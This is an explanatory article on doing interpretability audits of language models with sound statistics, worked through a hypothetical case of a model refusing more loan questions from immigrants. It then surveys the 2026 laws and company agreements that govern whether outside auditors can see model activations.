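Suppose the auditor keeps every feature whose difference is so large that an unrelated feature would reach it only once in 1,000 times. The threshold sounds strict, but the atlas has 65,536 features. If none of them had anything to do with the gap, the expected number to pass would be

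65,536 × 1/1,000 ≈ 66

If 90 features passed, about 66 of them, or three quarters, would probably be there by chance. Among those 66, an auditor could easily find one with a label that seems to explain the refusals. The average of 66 holds even if features are related, but related features tend to pass together, so a single audit could produce far fewer or far more false candidates. In one of Wu and Che's general residual dictionaries, which has 8,192 features, about eight would pass the same threshold by chance.

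The auditor can shorten the search by leaving out features that are inactive on all the loan questions. This is fair as long as the auditor doesn't look at the refusals when choosing which features to leave out. If 5,000 features remain, about five would pass by chance.

The auditor can also set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of features to keep the chance of even one false candidate at or below 5%. For the whole atlas, this gives a threshold of about 1 in 1.3 million, which a real but weak feature may fail to meet.

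Testing the candidates on new questions is often better. If 66 false candidates are tested again at the 1-in-1,000 threshold on 500 new pairs, there is only about a 6% chance that any of them will pass. A feature that is really associated with the gap has a good chance of passing both tests.

The auditor can also shuffle the labels to estimate how often chance would produce such a high score. They mark 60 of the 500 pairs at random as the ones with unequal treatment, repeat the ranking, and note the highest score that any feature reaches. If four of 999 shuffles produce a score at least as high as the real top score, the probability of such a score by chance is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. This figure already accounts for the number of features and the relations between them.

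None of these corrections covers choices the auditor doesn't record. Someone who tries three layers and four sets of prompts, then reports the best result, has searched far more than 65,536 possibilities. Wu and Che avoided one such problem in their audit of Qwen's political answers by fixing the direction before scoring its effects.

### Testing one candidate

Suppose a feature labelled "people whose legal status is in doubt" passes the test on the new questions. The auditor tests the label on unseen text and checks that the target has support for the feature. An atlas feature's strength comes from the panel, so the evidence so far mainly shows that the feature's strength in the panel helps predict which questions the target will refuse.

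Ablation tests whether the target's direction affects refusals. Removing half of the feature's contribution might lower the refusal rate for immigrants from 18% to 14%, and removing all of it might lower the rate to 10%. If the rate for people born in the country stays at 8%, the feature probably causes much of the gap. The auditor needs to report both rates, because ablating another feature might close the gap only by stopping the model from refusing anything. Steering can test the feature in the other direction, since adding it to questions from people born in the country should make the model refuse more of them.

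The auditor then repeats the intervention with, say, 99 random directions of the same size. A direction with no special role would have only a 1% chance of closing the gap more than all 99 do. However, most random directions may barely affect anything the model uses, so other features that are about as active on the same questions make a stricter comparison.

Checks for side effects should include questions close to the finding, not only distant subjects like those Wu and Che used for Qwen. In the loan case, the auditor should also ask the model to help forge a payslip, which it should still refuse, and ask about visa rules, where legal status does matter.

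Retraining an atlas changes its entry numbers, so to repeat the finding with another training run, the auditor has to look for a feature that is active on the same texts. If there is none, the ablation result still holds for the original direction in this target, but the auditor should no longer present the feature as a concept that other atlases would contain.

### What should the report contain?

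Wu and Che provide a template with seven entries. For the loan case, an auditor might fill it in like this:

| Entry | Loan finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | A feature for doubtful legal status contributes to extra refusals of immigrants |
| Channel | Atlas |
| Feature evidence | Feature number, automatic label, strongest example prompts and activations |
| Profile evidence | Support in the target and each panel model, and any residual evidence |
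| Behavioural evidence | Refusals of 18% and 8% on 500 matched pairs |
| Causal evidence | Refusals of 10% and 8% after ablation; unrelated answers unchanged |
| Scope | Panel, prompts, layer and open questions |

This template is a good minimum, especially because it requires causal evidence and a statement of scope. But it doesn't include the number of features searched, so a reader couldn't tell whether the auditor tested one feature or 65,536. It also leaves out the results for random directions and the checks that failed. Nor does it cover how the auditor selected the features and constructed the prompts, although Wu and Che ask for both elsewhere in the paper.

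It also does not call for a false-positive rate, which is how often the whole procedure reports a problem in models without one. The auditor could estimate this rate by auditing models that treat both groups alike. If the procedure reported a problem in three of 20 such models, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. Even such a rough estimate would help a reader decide how seriously to take the finding.

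Readers also need something to compare scores with. Mechanistic Validity's *Reference*, part of an online framework for mechanistic audits, requires auditors to calibrate every score against published values and lists any new measurements beside the original ones. A report on the loan finding could similarly give the effect of ablation beside the effects for other features in the same model.

### Who can get the activations?

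An outsider who can only chat with a model can carry out the first check in the table. Attaching the model to an atlas also requires reading its activations, and steering and ablation require changing them while the model is running. Anyone with enough computing power can do all of this with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer decides who can. Wu and Che say their method suits models that are open-weight or internally accessible.

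Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. This requirement applies to companies with revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The clause specifically includes unredacted versions of published documents but does not mention activations or model weights.

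What is necessary depends on the audit's purpose, which is to check whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that this means holding companies to their own standards. If a company's framework promised tests of its models' internals, an auditor could argue that checking this promise requires access to activations, but the Act doesn't settle the question. The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by a model that causes more than $1 billion in damage, so they wouldn't cover unequal treatment of loan questions.

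Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface for programs) or by further technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, though its wording may be broad enough to include them.

The other commitments of 2026 are voluntary. In September, six companies signed a White House document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged in it to have an outside auditor or evaluator review how they handle safety. Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's" and adds that there are no standards yet for what information such evaluators should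 have. An employee who studies model internals would need activations, but many other employees wouldn't, so the phrase doesn't settle whether evaluators would get them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on their task, assessors may receive access to materials including source code, training data and model checkpoints, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Assessors can read the model's activations if they can run the checkpoint with their own software, but not if they can only request answers from the model.

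Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, read their unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) and apply some of their own tools. The terms don't mention activations. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access under the pilot is not comparable to an employee's.

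Goodfire, which made the feature catalogue used in AuditBench, comes closest to having the kind of access an atlas needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will "analyze model internals". The work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire will have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a statement to NPR in which OpenAI said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

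An auditor with access to activations may still be unable to publish the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally. In an atlas audit, such rules could keep the example prompts or the feature's activations out of the report, so readers couldn't check the claim. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor using Wu and Che's template could include the same information under "scope".
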